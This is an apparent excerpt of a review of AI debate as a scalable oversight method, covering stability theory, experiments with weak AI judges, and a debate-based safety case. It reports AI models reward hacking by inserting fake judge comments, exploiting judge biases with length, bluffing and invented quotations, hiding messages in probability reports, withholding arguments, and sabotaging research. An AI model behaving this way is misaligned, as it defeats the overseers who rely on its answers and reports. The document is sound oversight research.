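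Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that this works for obfuscated arguments in general. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that needs a limited amount of extra computation and gives probabilities that Alice can't, on average, tell apart from the truth. The proof shows that Bob's strategy exists, but its construction needs the correct answers, so nobody could run it and training would have to find the strategy another way. The two debaters must also have similar abilities. In the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a simplified overview of the protocol and proofs, Irving said that a much stronger Alice might make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

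*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) was the first study to train language models with this protocol. It used two copies of a very small model, with about a billion parameters, on questions about the QuALITY texts, and larger models stood in for the human judge. The debaters exploited the estimator's weaknesses or said nothing informative, rather than learning to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory, in which each side plays nearly its best response, and what training produces. That may be right, but a model this small is a poor test. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed even to state a valid probability. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator directly on the larger models' verdicts about the smaller claims, which is not how Bob earns his reward in the theory.

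### The stability condition

Bob can use the same tactic against a sound argument. Suppose all 100 of Alice's claims are true and she knows it, but Bob again gives her answer 0% and each claim 99%. She is certain to win if she says his probability for any one claim is too low, but she wins only 0.01. If the payments were designed for much less delicate arguments, she would have lost more than that from Bob's initial lie. An honest prover can therefore rely on the protocol only if Bob can't reject a true conclusion by doubting each supporting claim very slightly.

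Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this requirement stability. Let z be the correct answers to the smaller claims, and let M be the rule that combines them into a verdict on the larger claim. Now imagine drawing a set of answers z′ at random, in any way at all, as long as each individual answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρ × ε

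In words, small doubts about the parts can create a doubt about the whole that is at most ρ times as large.

Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a drug show that it works, and that 66 of them do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. To reject her claim outright, Bob would have to give those papers, on average, about a 26% (17/66) chance of being wrong, and Alice could win a substantial payment by challenging one of these estimates. Here ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If each paper has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority is overturned is at most about 4%, even if the errors tend to occur together.

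In an argument that needs all of its 100 steps, ρ is 100. Each step can have a 1% chance of being wrong even though the conclusion is certain to be wrong, as in the example of the large number. A narrow majority is also unstable. If only 50 of the 99 papers support the drug, losing any one of those 50 overturns the claim, and ρ is 50.

Stability is a matter of degree, and the number of debates needed to get a useful training signal rises steeply with ρ. It grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of levels of splitting. For three levels, that is 64 when ρ is 4 and a million when ρ is 100. Breaking a long chain into smaller pieces doesn't avoid this. If Alice repeatedly halves a chain of 128 steps, each split has a ρ of only 2, but she needs seven levels to reach single steps, and 2⁷ is 128.

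The protocol needs stability only to let an honest Alice win, not to stop a dishonest one. If she is right but has only an unstable argument, she loses. The protocol can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones, so it rejects them all, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call erring on the side of safety. Their original definition of stability was mistaken, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who joined the project found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is from July 2026.

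### A simpler protocol and its limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for Bob to estimate probabilities. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. Bob works out ρ, the sensitivity of her conclusion to errors in the smaller claims. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and the debate continues from that claim until the judge checks a final one.

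In the example of the 99 papers, if Alice says that 66 support the drug when fewer than half do, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 26% chance of catching her. Over ten such debates, he has about a 95% chance of catching her at least once, without knowing in advance which papers she lied about. If she says that 50 of the 99 support the drug, he objects that the argument is too sensitive, and she loses even if she is telling the truth.

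This improves on prover-estimator debate in two main ways. The guarantee now holds for each question, rather than on average over many questions. Bob can also follow the same procedure whatever Alice does. In the older protocol, his best strategy depends on hers, so developers would have to keep retraining him as her strategy changed.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this general kind can do much better. If the best way of splitting a claim has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, any method that consults human judgment only by asking questions needs on the order of ρᵈ questions. Cleverer rules of this kind therefore can't make delicate arguments easy to check. A protocol could get past this limit only by using some knowledge of how human judgment works internally, and Li and colleagues doubt that the mathematical techniques for exploiting such knowledge could be adapted to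 people.

### What the theorems assume about people

In both protocols, the judge's answer to a final claim counts as the truth by definition, but real judges make mistakes. With three levels and a ρ of 4, the new protocol guarantees only that a lying Alice loses one debate in 64. If judges never err, an honest Alice never loses, so a single loss exposes a liar. But if judges get 1% of final claims wrong, an honest Alice loses 1% of her debates and a liar may lose only about 2.5%. The supervisor would need hundreds of debates to tell them apart.

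Running enough debates averages out random mistakes but not shared biases. When a commenter asked Irving what would happen if people always rated some kinds of claim wrongly, he replied that debate is a faster way to get the answer people would reach by working through the whole argument. If their biases would make that answer wrong, even a perfect debate protocol will produce the same wrong answer.

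The theorems also cover only whether the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater usually has many ways to win honestly and can choose the one that also serves another purpose. Their example is the version of doubly-efficient debate for uncertain judgments, in which one debater reports a long series of probabilities and the judge tolerates small errors. The debater could send one message by reporting slightly more than the true probability and another by reporting slightly less. Each report conveys almost no information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while the verdict stays correct.

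Their proof concerns what a transcript could reveal, not whether a human judge would notice it or be influenced by it. In a more familiar version of the problem, a debater says only true things but selects and orders them to leave a false impression about something other than the question being debated. The opponent has little reason to object if the verdict isn't affected. Holland and colleagues propose checking the reports from several rounds together, which would expose a persistent tilt, but this takes more of the judge's time and addresses only the kind of message they studied.

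### Whether real disputes are stable

Nobody has measured how many expert arguments are stable, and Brown-Cohen and Irving say their theory doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments. Barnes admired the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscation is, and Irving agreed. Barnes noted that the stability condition, as then defined, excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. Under the corrected definition, such arguments are possible but take a great deal of resources. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters supply proofs that Lean can check, and keeping debate for less precise claims.

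An argument can be stable even if everything depends on one point. If both sides know which point it is, ρ is 1, because Bob can go straight to it. By this measure, several of the disputes in earlier sections look fairly stable, because both sides knew which point mattered most: the first cases at the market in the COVID-19 debate, the settler mortality figures, and one step in Mochizuki's proof. These disputes continued because the narrower question was about as hard to judge as the original one, not because of obfuscation. The theorems, however, assume that splitting a claim eventually produces questions people answer correctly.

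The theorems also assume that everyone accepts the rule for combining the smaller claims, but experts often don't. For example, the forecasters who disagreed about AI also disagreed about whether extinction would require many things to go wrong or survival would require several things to go right.

Cases with a lot of separate evidence are the most promising, such as the ego depletion replication in 23 laboratories. If most laboratories clearly found no effect, a few errors would not change the overall result. But all 23 used the same modified task, so a defender of the original study can ignore the count and argue that the task was wrong. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that stable arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence, but acknowledge that a judge may be unable to tell whether the evidence is independent.

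The physics debates fall between these cases because they involved long chains of informal reasoning that neither a proof checker nor a count of studies could settle. Many questions people would want to ask a very capable AI, such as whether a plan will work, probably depend on the same kind of reasoning. Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, suggested testing how often stable arguments exist by having debaters argue over whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the proof hidden from the judge. Irving thought the experiments since 2020 had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem".

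## AI debaters judged by weaker AI models

Training AI by debate takes far more verdicts than people could supply, so another AI model would have to give most of them. That model would probably be older or smaller than the debaters, and less capable. Experiments with AI judges are therefore close to how developers would use debate. Researchers can also give the judge the whole problem, so that it has the same information as the debaters but less ability.

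### A critic who is free to agree

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and others had weaker models judge debates about mathematics, coding and logic. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these subjects than it had been with stories hidden from the judge, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). In that paper, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal set out to find when debate does help.

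In this version of debate, one copy of a strong model, the proposer, writes a solution, and another copy, the critic, decides whether to agree with it. Both then argue their positions, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. In the baseline, the proposer defends its solution to the judge without a critic. This baseline is harder for debate to beat than the usual consultancy, because the proposer chooses its answer rather than being assigned one.

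The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with grids. Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which averages a judge's scores for identifying right solutions and for identifying wrong ones. A judge that approved all of Claude Opus 4.6's puzzle solutions would be right about 61% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378. The scores in the table are from the team's June update, *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026).

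| Debaters | Judge | Task | Consultancy | Debate | Debate without rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.766 | 0.906 | 0.896 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.615 | 0.773 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.846 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.777 | 0.791 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.752 |

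Debate clearly helped three of the five judges, raising their accuracy by 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points, mainly because they approved fewer wrong solutions. The size of the gain depends partly on how the prompt is worded. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pair's macro-F1 gain fell by about half, from 14.0 points to 7.3.

Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions: the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. The three judges that improved nearly always did some checking of their own. Among the correct verdicts the team reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% without a critic but in only 16–31% with one. In the rest of the verdicts with a critic, it just summarised what the critic had written. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the experiment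 cannot separate their effects, and the team treats the explanation as a hypothesis.

The June update added mathematics problems, which make debate look slightly less useful. Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight combinations of models and tasks, but it did noticeably better than showing the judge only the solution, with nobody arguing for it, in only four. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after a debate, 0.682 after a consultancy and 0.750 with the solution alone, so the critic only offset the harm done by the proposer's advocacy.

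The update also casts doubt on how much the judges evaluated the answers themselves. On code, the larger Qwen pair's judge was correct in 87.5% of cases when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected because critics make more mistakes on hard problems, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. This does no harm while the critic is trying to be accurate. A commenter on the update objected that such a system is a "scaffolded grader" and not an adversarial debate. The objection is strong because, in debate as Irving and colleagues described it, the critic gains by getting a right answer rejected, so a judge that copies the critic would be easy to exploit.

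### Training on the judge's verdicts

It is hard to predict whether training on verdicts teaches a model to be right or only to be persuasive, because the judge rewards both. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes an early test, which trained a small open model to debate stories the judge could not see. The judge was a model at about the level of GPT-4. The trained model won 82.5% of debates against the version it had started from. As the debaters improved, they quoted more evidence. Models trained as consultants repeated themselves more and learned arguments that convinced this judge but not other models. Because the debaters had to defend whichever answer they were assigned, the experiment could not show whether training improves a model's own answers.

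Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate training at Google DeepMind on hard competition mathematics. One model played both Alice, who solves a problem, and Bob, who argues that her solution is wrong. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained Alice alone on the same judge's verdicts.

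Training Alice alone led to reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task properly. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. Alice learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of Alice's solutions contained them. The judge also became less careful, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

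With Bob in the game, Alice's accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%. The two-point gain is small, but the stability matters more because developers would use debate where they have no correct answers, and so could not tell when to stop training before accuracy fell. Some of the stability may come from slower training, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for the debates and used only half of each batch to improve Alice's solutions.

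Bob's behaviour was less encouraging. In early trials without a word limit, his critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge's weaknesses by default unless developers restrict them. They limited Bob to between 50 and 150 words, which prevented this but leaves little room to explain a subtle error. Bob also stopped following the standard prompt's instruction to confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often confirmed them, but by late in training he rarely conceded and instead quibbled about the wording of problems.

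Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, who trained a less capable model on easier mathematics. Its solutions also became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with harsh and baseless criticism. In the longer version of the game, the critic would first agree with a solution and then denounce it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solutions kept improving, presumably because the judge was still more likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one. Developers who only want the proposer's answers might accept this, but they could not use such a critic to warn them about errors.

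Two further experiments by Kenton and colleagues suggest that models learn to persuade the judge more easily than they learn to get the mathematics right. When the team repeated the training with a fifth of the problems, skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did, probably because the judge's weaknesses stay much the same from one problem to the next while the mathematics changes. The team also trained Bob using the correct answers. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones quite well, but improved only slowly when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. Irving and colleagues' claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie depends on the judge recognising a good refutation, which this judge often seems not to have done.

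### What another round adds

Extra rounds of debate did little to help AI judges in earlier experiments with hidden stories, and Elasky and colleagues also found little benefit from them. For the three judges that benefited from debate, removing the rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged, so nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement.

Kenton and colleagues likewise found no benefit from letting Alice answer Bob when they used their usual judge. They then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to 50 words. Bob responded by bluffing, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. When Alice could reply, the judge became more reliable and paid more attention to the mathematics, and Alice's accuracy nearly matched what she had achieved with the stronger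 judge and no reply. Like Bob, she used capital letters and accusations, so her replies were not a model of honest argument. Still, this is the best evidence in these studies that rebuttal helps, and it helped when the judge depended most on the debaters.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the same question without training any models. For each problem, the team generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. To imitate what training would reward, they selected the solutions, critiques and replies that did best with a weak judge. On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's opinion alone raised the win rate and lowered accuracy. Adding a critique reversed the fall in accuracy, and adding a reply raised accuracy further. A reply also raised accuracy on visual puzzles but lowered it on proofs in Lean. The main experiments used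 only 28 problems, so differences between the types of problem could easily be due to chance.

In the same experiments, selecting the most damaging critiques improved accuracy no more than using ordinary ones. Debate is supposed to work because each side pushes the other to improve, but this result suggests an untrained critic may be enough. Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in early trials, where training Alice against a critic that did not train alongside her worked no better than training her alone. The methods are too different to say which result is more typical. Arcadia Alignment also thinks a better critic might matter only after the proposer has learned to get past an ordinary one.

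### Debaters who defend what they do not believe

Adding a round can also change who speaks last. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) compared debates where both sides wrote at the same time with ones where one side replied to the other. When the sides took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing of models. In many of the debates by Elasky and colleagues, both sides write each rebuttal without seeing the other's, which avoids part of this problem.

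Carro and colleagues were mainly interested in what debaters believe. A debater that defends a wrong answer is lying only if it believes the answer is wrong, and most experiments don't check whether it does. The team gave four models 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions, five times each and again in different words, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. They treated a model's consistent answer as its belief. The models then debated these questions before a weaker AI judge.

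All four models won more often when they defended what they believed. But when another model compared individual arguments without knowing what the debaters believed, it rated the ones that went against a debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more. Carro and colleagues take the higher win rates as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

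A simpler explanation is that models from different companies learn from similar text and may share many moral views, so when a debater defended its own belief, the judge may often have already agreed. The judge's choices fit this explanation. In simultaneous debates on the same question, it chose the same side about 84% of the time, whichever models were arguing. The questions also have no agreed answers, so the experiment measures persuasion and cannot show whether the judge got closer to the truth.

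When debaters could choose which side to defend and the researchers described a judge whose values conflicted with a model's own, the model often chose the side the judge would like over the one it believed. Without such a description, it rarely argued against its beliefs. In training, this tendency could lead both debaters to favor the judge's existing opinion, so the judge would hear no serious case against it.

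### Models that try to agree

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced competitive debate with a joint search for the crux of the disagreement. On each turn, two models that disagree read each other's arguments, identify the point on which they differ, and either keep their own answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then gives the final answer. The team tested the method on 620 very hard multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two models had initially answered correctly.

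| Method | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Both models argue independently | 57.0% |
| Models look for the crux together | 62.1% |
| Always trust the stronger model | 64.6% |

The comparison with debate is less impressive than it looks because debate did poorly. One of the two answers was always right, so a judge choosing between them at random would score 50%. Debate narrowed the judge's choice to those two answers, but the arguments apparently added nothing. The judge did better when it read two independent arguments, and better still when it ignored the arguments and trusted the stronger model, although in practice a supervisor may not know which model is stronger.

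The debates also differed from those the theory describes. Each model defended an answer it had reached by itself, so neither was deliberately arguing for a wrong answer, and neither had been trained to debate. The judges were very weak. With more capable judges, debate did about three or four points better than the collaborative method. The 12.9-point gap therefore mostly shows that judges don't benefit from arguments they can't follow.

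The collaborative method avoids this problem by hardly using the judge. The models agreed in about 98% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, the judge for which the team reports figures, accepted 605 of their 607 joint answers. The judge's accuracy is therefore essentially the rate at which the models agreed on the correct answer. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three sets, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 nearly always agreed, but they had usually persuaded each other of the wrong answer, and the judge was right only 38.6% of the time.

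Jiang and colleagues report the share of each kind of decision, which is enough to calculate how often a model abandoned its answer on a given turn.

| Model | When its answer was right | When its answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o gave up its answer almost every time, whether or not the answer was right. For the first two models, hearing a counterargument did very little to separate true answers from false ones, and the pair scored lower together (56.5%) than a judge who read their separate arguments (59.3%). The other two gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, and pairing them produced nearly all of the method's advantage. Human experts in the earlier cases mostly refused to change their positions, whereas these models changed theirs too easily, and doing so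 did not reliably bring them closer to the truth.

The models' stated confidence would not have alerted anyone to their wrong answers. They rated their confidence high, medium or low, and the researchers converted these ratings to 75%, 50% and 25% and scored them by squared error. A high rating scores 0.06 when the answer is right and 0.56 when it is wrong. The models averaged 0.07–0.14 when right and 0.41–0.55 when wrong, so every model must have reported high confidence more than half the time when it was wrong. Jiang and colleagues describe the models as well calibrated when they chose the right answer, but any model that always reports high confidence will look well calibrated on the questions it gets right. These averages combine all the turns, so they don't show whether confidence rose as the models argued.

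The experiment probably understates the risk of shared error. Jiang and colleagues excluded every question on which both models began with the same wrong answer. In ordinary use, the models would agree on those questions at once, and a supervisor would see no dispute. The researchers also assumed that both models were honestly trying to find the answer. A deceptive model could mislead its supervisor by defending a wrong answer until an easily swayed model, such as GPT-4o, accepted it.

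### What a safety case would need from debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what such an argument would look like for an AI trained by debate. Most of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their example is an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

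1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small while the system is in use, because training continues.
4. The system cannot do unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The fourth claim depends on the setting. The AI would work in a data centre with no outside connection, and the company would reset the data centre after each job. Suppose sabotage takes ten bad actions, and the AI takes 200 actions per job with a 1% error rate. It would make two errors per job on average, and if errors were independent, the chance of ten or more would be less than 1 in 20,000. A scheming AI might save its errors for one job, so the company would also need evidence that the AI cannot coordinate them.

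None of the experiments tested such a setting, but several bear on the other three claims. Kenton and colleagues have some evidence for the first, because Alice and Bob seemed to stop improving against each other about 40% of the way through training, with no sign of cycling through the same strategies. This does not show that they had found the best strategies. Guan and Hou trained very small models with the prover-estimator protocol, the one intended in the sketch, and those models fell well short of the best play.

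Debaters might also deliberately withhold good counterarguments to keep people from learning about them, and training can't reward arguments that a model never makes. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction until she was about as accurate as usual. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model that gives wrong answers on instruction isn't protecting a goal of its own.

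The second claim looks weaker after the 2026 experiments. The sketch requires a game in which honesty is the best strategy for both debaters. In the game that Kenton and colleagues used, Alice's answers improved, but Bob learned to quibble, or to make things up when the judge was weaker. A different protocol might prevent this, and the sketch also assumes a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments.

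It also assumes good judges. Training would use a model that simulates human judgment, and UK AISI explains in its online version of the sketch that the main danger is systematic error. If the judge favours long critiques or emphatic language, for example, training finds and exploits that bias. The institute expected good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure.

Debate training has the most to offer on the third claim, which requires a reward that keeps working under constant training. In mathematics, the judge's verdicts alone did not keep working as a reward, while debate held up much better. But every training experiment here used problems with a known final answer, whereas the AI in the sketch would design experiments and draw conclusions from them. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling plausible arguments from sound ones on questions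 like these. Buhl and colleagues did not think current techniques could support a strong safety case.
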